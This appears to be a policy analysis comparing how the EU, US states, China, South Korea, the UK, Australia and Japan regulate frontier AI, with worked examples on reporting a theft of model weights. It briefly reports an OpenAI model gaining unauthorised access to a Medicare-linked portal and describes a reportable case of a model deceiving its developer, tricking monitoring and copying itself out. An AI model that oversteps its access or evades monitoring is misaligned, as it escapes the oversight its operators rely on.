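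His answer is persuasive about the present arrangement but doesn't show that an agency would be independent, since a president would probably choose its head. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would better protect a developer from a hostile official, and Congress could require all three whichever body reviews the models. The reviewer would also need enough engineers to test models. The EU's AI Office may not have enough, with about 36 people in its evaluation unit.

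### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Neither needs the president's consent. A committee could demand the evidence behind the June 12 letter and the text of the unpublished framework, although the administration might resist or try to keep classified parts secret.

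Overriding state laws will probably become harder, because any bill to do so will need Democratic support to pass either house. Some Democrats might accept a single national law if it were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced.

A statutory reviewer is further off. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but notes that Trump would still have to sign it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump has opposed new AI rules, though he signed an accord stating that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Supporters could also add a narrower provision, such as a requirement to give written reasons for restricting a model, to a defence or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto.

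## Setting the scope: one model and one breach under six sets of rules

If the new Congress writes a law on frontier AI, it will have to decide which developers the law covers. Existing laws and bills base this on training compute, cost, revenue or a decision by an authority, and each of these criteria can leave out a dangerous model.

### Where to draw the line

Training compute is the most common test. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 and count any later fine-tuning by the developer. South Korea also uses 10^26, but only covers systems that use the most advanced technology of the day and whose risks could widely and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

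Developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the amount falls by two-thirds every year. If a model takes 2×10^26 operations to train today, an equally dangerous one would take about 6.7×10^25 next year, which is below the American threshold, and 7.4×10^24 in three years, which is below the EU's as well.

Distillation makes small models capable sooner. A developer has a large model answer millions of questions and trains a small one on the answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. According to Willkie (2025), an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. It covered other models only if they used more than 10^26 operations and their compute cost more than $100 million. Legislators later dropped both cost tests.

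If the price of computing halves, a $120 million training run becomes a $60 million one, and an equally capable model falls below the law's cost threshold. A developer that owns its chips also has some discretion in how it calculates the cost of a training run.

A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, though a reasonable one to whether it can afford to comply. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for large frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model and still have almost no sales. It would have to report incidents, because that duty applies to frontier developers regardless of revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. But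 under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek a fine only from a large developer.

The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. This is the best available way to cover small, capable models, but officials have to find them first. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or reaching equivalent capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Counting operations is fairly simple, but a developer with a small model has to judge its capabilities instead and has a reason to understate them.

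The EU can also correct its threshold more easily than California can. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

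### Two companies and a stolen model

Company A trained its model with 3×10^25 operations and has revenue of $300 million. Company B used 2×10^26 operations and has revenue of $2 billion. On Monday 11 January 2027, when New York's law will be in force, each finds that an intruder has copied its model weights. Nobody was hurt, the intruder took no personal data, and the companies' services kept running.

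We assume that both companies offer a chatbot to the public in all six jurisdictions, which few real companies could do, and that the laws don't change before that Monday. The last column of the table covers general laws on cyber incidents, which apply whether or not the victim develops AI.

| Jurisdiction | Do AI rules cover A? | Do AI rules cover B? | Report under AI rules | Report under general cyber law |
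|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | To the AI Office by Saturday, if the company signed the code of practice; otherwise disputable | To a national cyber authority by Tuesday, if the company counts as a cloud provider |
| South Korea | Not the frontier duties | Only if B meets the two extra conditions | No separate report | To the science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency by Tuesday |
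| California | No | Yes | No | No state report; a listed company may have to tell investors |
| New York | No | Yes | No | As in California |
| China | Yes | Yes | No separate report | To the provincial internet regulator within four hours, if the incident is serious enough |
| UK | Voluntary code only | Voluntary code only | No | Probably not |

### Why the smaller company reports and the larger one doesn't

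Company A used less than a sixth of company B's compute, yet A may have to report the theft to the AI Office, while B need not report it to California. The EU's rules cover A because of where they set the compute threshold. California doesn't require a report from B because the theft falls outside the state's definition of an incident.

Under the enacted text of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes property damage as another trigger, but that clause doesn't include it. Property damage counts only under a separate clause on catastrophic risks, and only above $1 billion. A thief could therefore use B's model to do $50 million of damage without B having to report anything under SB 53.

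One part of the definition does apply before anyone is harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. B might therefore have had to report within 15 days if its own model had tricked the monitoring system and copied itself out, but it does not have to report a human burglar taking the same files.

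New York now uses the same definition, but its earlier bill did not. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that bill listed unauthorised access to model weights as an example of a reportable safety incident and gave developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Under that bill, B would probably have had to report by Thursday. New York's legislators made it easier for companies to follow both states' laws by bringing theirs close to California's, but they also gave up the early warning that the earlier bill would have provided.

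It is not entirely clear whether the EU's five-day reporting deadline covers a theft of weights that causes no further harm. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the code expressly includes the theft of weights. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own.

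A company could therefore argue that a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a serious incident. The Commission could reply that losing weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to property, though the company still has its own copy. A signatory would be unwise to rely on the company's argument, because it has promised to report and would attract closer scrutiny by staying silent. A company that never signed could make the argument more easily. If the theft counts, that company must report "without undue delay" under Article 55, which sets no number of days.

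A signatory first reports what happened, which model was involved and what it is doing in response. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the code, an incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, even though the thief may still have copies of the stolen file.

### What ordinary cyber law adds

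Outside the EU and the United States, AI rules add few requirements for this breach. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, no government there required AI-specific incident reports. Older hacking laws cover part of what the AI rules leave out.

South Korea's Network Act gives online service providers 24 hours to report an intrusion, even if no one was hurt. Company A is too small for the country's frontier AI duties, but it still has to report the breach there by Tuesday. The AI Basic Act doesn't give B a deadline for reporting a particular incident, even if B meets all three conditions.

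China's deadline is the shortest. Rules in force since November 2025 give ordinary network operators four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. An incident is serious enough if, for example, it causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A company that still has the original weights would find it hard to say what it has directly lost, but with only four hours to decide, a cautious company would probably report the breach.

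In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers, among others, to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The Commission's rules for these providers count the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident, which should cover the theft of most secret model weights. A company that sells access to a hosted model plausibly counts as a cloud provider, depending on how it provides the service. If so, it could have to send one report to a national cyber authority by Tuesday and another to the AI Office by Saturday. The Cyber Resilience Act also sets a 24-hour deadline for a first warning, but it mainly matters if the intruder compromised a product the company sells.

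American states have long required companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but model weights don't normally count as personal data. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules in 2023 that require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. If B is listed and decides that the theft is material, California's officials might learn of it from a stock market filing.

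UK law probably doesn't require either company to tell anyone about the breach. Britain's regulations on network and information systems cover cloud providers, but a provider has to report an incident only if it substantially affects the provider's service, and copying a file doesn't interrupt the service. Data protection law doesn't require notification either, because the intruder took no personal data.

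### Whether theft should count before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues argue that some events should trigger a report before harm occurs. They compare the theft of a model's weights to a case of smallpox, which countries must report to the World Health Organization however few people are ill. They say an early trigger makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm.

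Stolen weights clearly meet the first and third conditions, because a thief can copy them within minutes and run the copies on private computers, where the developer can't see what they do. Whether they meet the second condition depends on the model, so an early trigger might exempt any model less capable than one anybody can download, as the EU code does for its security measures.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents, but none was a theft of weights, so their case for this trigger rests on the comparison with other fields. It is still a good case. They propose early triggers for only a few kinds of event, all of them serious, so the usual objection that officials would get too many reports of minor events is weak here.

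### If someone is injured

Suppose that on Wednesday 20 January the thief uses B's model to attack a hospital, a patient is seriously hurt, and B finds out the same day. The theft now counts under both American states' rules.

| Where B reports | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New York, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after B has reason to believe that an incident occurred | Saturday 23 January |
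| California, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Thursday 4 February |
| EU, to the AI Office, under the code | 15 days for serious harm to health | Thursday 4 February |

In both states, B must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code's deadline is ten days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A signatory that reported the theft within five days would already have given the AI Office the most urgent information.

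Company A would still owe neither state a report, even if its stolen model had killed someone, because its training compute is below 10^26.

The dates also depend on B learning that its model was used in the attack. The thief runs the copy elsewhere, so B has no logs to check, and the hospital may never discover which model the attacker used. The American states have thus tied the duty to a fact that the developer may learn late or never. If B had reported the theft on 11 January, investigators would at least have known to look for the model.

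### If the model serves a bank

Now suppose that nobody is injured, but the stolen model is one that a bank uses to help detect fraud. The theft matters to the bank even if its service never stops, because a criminal with the weights can try thousands of fake transactions on a private copy until some get through, and then use those on the bank.

EU banks must report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must generally send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Gomez and colleagues list some of the thresholds used to judge an incident, such as whether it affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, or costs more than €100,000. A silent theft at a supplier might meet none of these until the fraud begins. The AI Act will add little for banks.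 According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, incidents with financial firms' AI systems will require a further report under the Act only if they involve fundamental rights, such as a discriminatory loan decision.

In New York, a bank supervised by the Department of Financial Services must report an incident at a supplier within 72 hours if the incident is reasonably likely to do material harm to the bank's operations. The department also houses the new AI office, so it could learn of the theft from the bank even though B, whose weights the intruder took, has no duty to report it under the AI law.

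The bank's involvement makes the most difference in the UK, where financial firms must tell the Financial Conduct Authority anything about themselves that it would reasonably expect to be told. That could well include the copying of a fraud model. But the bank can report only what it knows, and unless its contract requires the developer to disclose a theft, it may not learn of one until the fraud losses begin.

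## Why governments choose differently

If an intruder copied the same model weights in China and in Britain, Chinese officials might hear of it within four hours, while British officials might never hear. Scholars, officials and companies have offered at least eight explanations for differences like this. Each fits some governments well, but they fit less well when two similar governments chose differently or when one government changed its mind.

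| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A frontier industry at home | A government goes easy on its own developers, or takes control of them |
| Rivalry and threat | Rivalry with another power leads to lighter rules, and a serious incident to stricter ones |
| Legal tradition and existing regulators | A government uses the kind of instrument it already has |
| Administrative capacity | A government with few specialists prefers guidance, or enforces its laws late |
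| Company lobbying | Rules lose the duties that companies most dislike |
| Public attitudes to risk | Countries with worried citizens have stricter rules |
| Market size | Large markets legislate early and hope others will follow |
| Changes of government | Policy changes when another party takes office |

### Hosting the developers

A government that hosts frontier developers has jobs and tax revenue to protect, so it might set lenient requirements. It can also control those developers more directly than any foreign government can, so it might set strict ones. The United States and China have each done some of both. An explanation based on where developers are located fits almost any policy unless it specifies when a government will protect its developers and when it will control them.

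If some governments choose light rules to protect their frontier developers and others choose them because they have none, the location of the industry explains very little. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore prefer guidance because they have little influence over foreign developers and because strict rules would put their own smaller firms even further behind. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.

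Schwab and colleagues noticed that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted the most demanding bills in their sample of middle powers, apart from the EU's law. Three of the four are in the lower half of their ranking of national weight in AI, while several countries with more developed AI industries prefer voluntary approaches. The researchers ask whether governments propose less demanding rules as their AI industries grow, but do not answer the question.

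There are reasons to doubt this explanation. None of the four bills is law yet, and a demanding bill has few consequences for a government until companies have to comply with it. Japan and South Korea are third and fourth in the same ranking, but only South Korea has a binding law on the largest models. A better test would compare enacted requirements with a direct measure of each country's AI industry, such as private investment, across many more countries.

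California is the clearest evidence that governments don't always spare their own developers. It passed SB 53 even though Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there. Colorado has no comparable developer, yet it weakened its broad 2024 law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing and insurance. It delayed the law after pressure from industry and the federal government, and in May 2026 it removed the duties to manage risks and assess impacts, according to CERRE. That law dealt with discrimination more than security, so the comparison is loose.

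California's industry affected what the state's law requires. In CERRE's interpretation, Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 to avoid harming innovation, and legislators later dropped compulsory outside evaluations from SB 53 amid industry opposition. Illinois, where none of the four companies is based, kept such evaluations. New York weakens this contrast, because its legislators also dropped the evaluations even though none of the four is based there.

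### What companies ask for

Some of the best evidence on what companies want comes from a public consultation on how to regulate AI, which the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) analysed 505 of the 1,216 replies, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who had not identified themselves. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the 505.

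Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They also rated six possible legal requirements, including record-keeping, human oversight, and robust and accurate systems. The researchers averaged each set of six answers and used regression to estimate a typical score for each kind of respondent.

| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
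|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, but on average they still considered mandatory requirements important. Technology companies seemed less worried than other businesses, though the difference was only marginally significant. They wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did.

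Tallberg and colleagues also scored each country's commercial AI sector from 0 to 10. Predicted business support for legal requirements fell from about 4.4 with the weakest possible sector to about 4.1 with the strongest, and the gap between businesses and other respondents widened. This fits the idea that a stronger industry argues harder for light rules. But the fall is small, and support was well above the middle of the support scale even among businesses in the strongest sectors.

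The study measures what organisations asked for, but not whether they got it. The organisations chose whether to reply, and those that did replied more than two years before ChatGPT came out. None of the six requirements was specifically about protecting a model from attackers. An organisation can also easily support human oversight in a questionnaire and later oppose a particular duty. When the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter calling for laxer regulation.

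In an essay, a doctoral researcher at the University of Turku partly blames lobbying for the lack of federal AI legislation in the United States. Yet many of the companies that lobbied at the federal level also lobbied in California, which passed a law without the duties they most disliked. Lobbying seems to explain what gets removed from a law better than why one government legislates and another does not.

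### New governments and old ones

| Case | Did another party take office? | Did the policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, July 2024 | Yes | Not much |
| California, 2024 to 2025 | No | Yes, from a veto to a milder law |
| Australia, 2025 to 2026 | No | Yes, twice |

Federal AI policy in the United States changed between December 2024 and February 2025, while the constitution, courts and AI companies stayed the same. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The change of president explains the timing much better than growing rivalry with China does. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform in July 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a powerful model in January 2025.

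The policy was also easy to reverse, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. The EU, by contrast, needed about eight months of negotiation just to delay parts of the AI Act. A change of government should therefore matter most where the previous government had not put its policy into statute.

Even in the United States, the party in office only partly explains the government's choices. CERRE distinguishes Trump's first six months, when the administration mainly removed rules, from the period after the AI Action Plan of July 2025, when it began to assert influence over areas ranging from chips and power supply to technical standards. The administration considered mandatory review of new models in the spring of 2026 and decided against it in June.

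Britain's Conservative government proposed a voluntary code on AI security two months before losing power to Labour. Labour published the code and promised binding requirements for the few companies with the most powerful models. But at the end of July 2026, none of the binding British provisions that Schwab and colleagues had found placed a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

### Australia's two reversals

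In 2024 Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. On 2 December 2025 the same government dropped them. Its National AI Plan would instead build on "existing legal and regulatory frameworks", as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported. The plan also aimed to improve Australia's reputation as a place to invest in AI.

*Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this a major reversal. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) said the government had given business what it wanted. Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, had already left the industry post, so a change of minister may have mattered even without a change of party. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science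 and Resources, still allows for targeted new laws where needed.

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding rules for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, though the legislation is still to come. Companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

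The immediate cause was a breach in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal connected to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported the breach, and the government commissioned a review in September. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

Ministers had started planning new AI laws before the review. In July the Attorney-General's Department listed a legal duty of care for AI companies among the government's priorities. That month the government also set up an office to design and legislate a national AI standard. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* mentions copyright protection, as well as energy and water requirements for large data centres. The breach therefore probably influenced what the government decided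 to regulate more than its willingness to legislate.

The governing party, prime minister, legal system and market size stayed the same through both reversals, so none of them alone can explain the changes. A wish for investment does not explain them either, because the government dropped the guardrails in a plan meant to attract investors, and ministers later presented national standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* as a way to get AI investment "on Australia's terms".

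The two sets of rules would also affect different companies. The guardrails would have applied to the many Australian businesses that use AI in high-risk settings. The frontier duties will apply almost entirely to foreign developers, so local firms have much less reason to object to them.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are both rich democracies allied with the United States. Both have large electronics industries, and neither has a developer above California's compute threshold. Yet South Korea's AI law includes fines, while Japan's does not.

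GIGA (2025), a paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, describes how Japan moved away from stricter regulation towards a mix of European and American approaches. It suggests several causes, including Trump's return to office, the global AI race and the difficulty of judging whether advanced models are safe. It adds that Japan's ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in October 2024, which made major reforms harder.

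Political trouble at home is a weak explanation, because South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the president. The American explanation fits better, since South Korea legislated just before Trump took office and Japan four months after, and South Korea has since put its fines on hold. But two dates are not much evidence, and South Korea may have paused the fines because companies had had little time to prepare.

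Administrative habits may also matter. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A government whose guidance companies obey has less need for fines. Japan and South Korea may also differ less in practice than on paper, since South Korea's fines are small and a Japanese ministry can refuse a supplier a contract worth far more.

### Five responses to the same models

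In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos and other models that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities gave governments roughly the same warning.

| Government | What it did in 2026 | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary testing, then an export-control letter to Anthropic, then a voluntary accord | Agreements with companies and a 2018 export law |
| EU | Sent developers formal requests for information | The AI Act of 2024 |
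| UK | Told financial firms how existing rules applied to the threat | Rules on operational resilience |
| Japan | Still had no binding rule on general-purpose AI at the end of July | Ministry guidance and government purchasing |
| China | Updated its governance framework and proposed export controls on AI | Its standards committee and trade controls |

Most of these governments used what they already had, which supports the explanation that existing institutions shape the requirements. American officials used export law to respond to a jailbreak, even though it was poorly suited to the task. Australia is the exception, because it had no suitable law and announced one after a model got into a government system.

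Governments weigh security threats, which favor stricter rules, against rivalry with other countries, which favors lighter ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies cite this rivalry to argue for lighter rules and offer the government voluntary cooperation in return. Trump gave a similar reason for postponing an order on testing in May 2026. Yet his administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic within two weeks of his signing a softer version of the order.

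Rivalry seems to explain why the American and Chinese measures both limited what foreigners could obtain. It should also make both governments worry about the theft of model weights, but the American accord of September did not mention weight security, and China's chatbot assessment has no specific rule on it.

The table oversimplifies the comparison. The EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026 because legislators had chosen that date two years earlier, and China might have updated its framework anyway. The governments also had different opportunities to act, since American officials could call a developer in their own country, while Japanese officials would have had to influence a foreign one.

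### Worried citizens

The countries most worried about AI do not always have the strictest rules. *How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew Research Center report based on surveys in 25 countries in the spring of 2025, found that a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was about 50% in the United States, among the highest, and 16% in South Korea, the lowest. Of the two, only South Korea has a national AI law with binding safety duties.

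A survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published the same year, found that 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. Only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The Australian government dropped its mandatory guardrails later that year.

Public opinion may still matter once an incident draws people's attention. By the time Albanese announced the new rules, unease had grown after several hacking incidents and ministers were concerned about public distrust, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In the United States, worried voters may have had more influence on state legislators than on the president.

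The surveys are only a rough guide to public views on AI security because they ask about AI in general. Few respondents can have a firm view on how a company should encrypt its model weights, and someone may worry about losing a job to AI without caring whether the model could be stolen.

### The hope of exporting rules

Anu Bradford's Brussels effect gives lawmakers in a large market a reason to legislate early. A company that sells in the EU must follow EU rules there, and it may follow them everywhere if making a separate version for other markets is expensive. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford set out five conditions for this effect: a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, strict rules, consumers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product or practice that is hard to divide between markets.

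Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about the last condition. After the EU's data protection law of 2016, many companies rebuilt their data-handling systems and had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would be expensive.

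Each argument seems right about a different duty. It is very hard to limit the protection of model weights to one jurisdiction. A developer that keeps identical copies in Dublin and Virginia gains little by guarding only the Dublin copy, because a thief needs just one. Reporting is easy to limit, since the same developer can tell the EU's AI Office about a theft without telling California. If EU law does improve security elsewhere, the improvement should appear in how companies guard their models before it appears in what they disclose to other governments.

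There is less evidence that other governments copy the EU's text. Even South Korea, which also uses a compute threshold, set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The EU's rules may also lead a small neighbour to write fewer of its own. Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant Swiss document, and an expert who reviewed the entry thought Switzerland was relying on the reach of the EU's AI Act.

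A government can export its rules without having a huge market, as Britain did by taking its voluntary security code to a European standards body. The American government also hopes to spread its standards, and its AI Action Plan calls for the rest of the world to adopt them along with American AI systems and hardware. Governments with light rules and governments with strict rules both hope to export them, so this hope doesn't explain why a government chooses one kind over the other.

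### Market, state and rights

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford described three ways of governing digital technology. The American model relies on the market, the Chinese model on the state and the European model on rights. CERRE still uses her idea of digital empires but already considers the book dated.

The United States has changed most. Its government took a company's newest models offline with a day's notice, which a government that trusted the market would be unlikely to do. CERRE argues that federal policy since the Action Plan has moved closer to China's, with the state and companies working closely together, but this overstates the similarity in AI security. A Chinese company cannot open a chatbot to the public until officials accept its filing, whereas American developers normally release models without permission, and one of Anthropic's customers was free to challenge the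 June controls in court.

China fits its label of "state-driven" best, at least on content. But the pass marks it sets for chatbots cover content, not cybersecurity. The label gives a reasonable idea of who makes the decisions, but it is a poor guide to how well anyone protects a model.

The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonise the single market, although the Act also protects rights. In 2026, legislators postponed the Act's rules on recruitment and credit scoring, which protect individual rights most directly.

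Countries outside the three are even harder to classify. GIGA lists Japan with South Korea, France and Germany as cautious countries that emphasise comprehensive rules, but elsewhere describes Japan's policy as a hybrid. Prabhakar and colleagues compare eight jurisdictions as "policy portfolios", in which one government can combine binding duties, voluntary guidance and support for industry. This approach is less memorable than three models, but it can describe Britain, which has financial supervisors with real powers and a voluntary code for AI developers.

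### Scope, scale and force

The explanations compete less than they seem to, because they often account for different features of a rule.

The EU, Colorado and Australia have all retreated from rules that would affect many ordinary businesses, but the EU kept its rules for frontier developers on schedule and Australia announced new ones. This may be because rules on everyday uses impose costs on local firms in every district, and because the incidents of 2026 involved frontier models. The EU's delay also had a more practical cause, since the technical standards were late. The pattern is still a little surprising, because a few rich companies should find it easier to lobby than thousands of small ones.

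Lobbying and administrative capacity seem to matter more for how extensive the requirements are. Companies have been most successful at removing expensive or intrusive duties, such as outside evaluations. A government with weak capacity can still pass a demanding law, as the EU did, but may struggle to enforce it. The EU has few people to evaluate models, and South Korea suspended its fines after finishing its detailed rules late.

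The force of a government's requirements depends largely on the powers it already has and on who is in office. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the middle powers differ more in their institutional starting points than in their views of what matters. This is their judgement, not a measured result, but it fits how financial supervisors used guidance to put pressure on banks. The American reversal of 2025 shows how quickly requirements can lose force when they depend on one president's orders.

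Any verdict has to be tentative because there are so few governments to compare. If each of the eight explanations either applied to a government or didn't, there would be 256 possible combinations. The twenty jurisdictions in the middle-power study plus the United States and China make 22 cases, so at least 234 combinations would have no example. Only two of the 22 host frontier developers.

The causes also overlap. The EU has a large market, experienced regulators, a tradition of protecting rights and no developer above California's compute threshold. Any of these could explain why it legislated, and nobody can test them separately. Governments copy one another too, so New York's decision to follow California is hardly independent evidence.

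Comparing one government before and after a change avoids some of these problems, but it is better at detecting sudden changes with a clear date, such as a new president or a security breach. A legal tradition hardly changes in a decade, so this method will usually miss its influence even if it is large.

Australia will soon provide a useful test of developers' lobbying power. None of the leading developers has its headquarters there, and the government has promised independent evaluation of their models. If Parliament removes that requirement, as California's legislators did with theirs, it would suggest that developers can weaken a law even where they have few jobs to threaten.

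## How agreement on safety survives different rules

Australia and Britain both signed the Bletchley Declaration and endorsed the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, but only Australia has announced a regulator that could penalise frontier developers. Governments can share a principle in at least two ways and still write different laws. They may agree on what developers should do but disagree about why, or they may agree on the wording and change very little in practice.

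### Agreeing on practice or agreeing on words

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people accept the same practical outcome for different reasons. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment, for example, may still agree on a sentence. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to two groups of AI policy researchers, one concerned with present harms and the other with more advanced AI. Both groups could support a policy against AI-generated disinformation. The paper recommends such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

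Researchers can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, and this idea extends fairly easily to governments. One government may want developers to encrypt model weights to keep them from terrorists, another to keep them from a foreign rival, and a third to protect its companies' trade secrets. All three can require the same encryption and access logs without settling which reason matters most.

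Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits. The three governments would disagree if a developer published its model's weights, because the first might want to stop it, while the third would have no reason to object to a company giving away its own secret. Governments may also agree on a principle so vague that it leads to no particular action. The OECD's Principle 1.4, on secure and safe AI, comes close to this.

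The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. The structures may have little connection with daily work, a gap Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A company might put up no-smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them.

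A government could likewise sign a declaration and open a safety institute because respected governments do so, while developers carry on as before. Its officials may be sincere but lack the staff or legal powers to act on the declaration.

| | Governments' reasons | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorised agreement | Different | Similar, even under different laws |
| Decoupling | Expressed in the same words | Unchanged, or different from country to country |

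The best evidence would come from inside companies. Researchers could compare how developers control access to their model weights before and after their governments endorsed a text on the subject, and over the same period in countries that never endorsed it. If governments really agree on practice, the controls should become more alike even where the laws differ and no official is checking. Under decoupling, only the published policies would become more alike.

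The comparison over time is necessary because developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, so similar controls might have nothing to do with governments. It would also help to track what developers do after a government institute finds a dangerous fault in a model. If they regularly delay the release or fix the fault, the institute has a practical effect.

### One principle, many duties

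*AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024), published by the policy monitor Global Trade Alert, studied how governments had turned Principle 1.4 into national rules. It found that requirements varied between governments, and it compared five kinds in detail: system safety, data security, registration or licensing, prohibitions, and testing. Even governments that had chosen the same kind of requirement differed on the specifics.

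For example, China mainly has providers test their chatbots' answers for forbidden content, while California has large developers assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Both governments can claim they require testing in line with the principle, but a model could easily pass one test and do badly on the other.

Digital Policy Alert's *policy areas per OECD Principle* counted 744 requirements in eleven AI rulebooks and found that governments had drawn on ten policy areas, including consumer protection, data governance and content moderation. This probably explains some of the differences between their requirements, since an official who starts from consumer law will write a different duty from one who starts from product testing.

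Giardini and colleagues deliberately compared texts of different legal force. The Chinese texts were three sets of regulations. The US texts were a non-binding blueprint, a voluntary NIST framework and President Biden's now-revoked executive order. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how differently governments interpret the principle, but not of how much any company has to do.

### Twenty middle powers: similar form, different force

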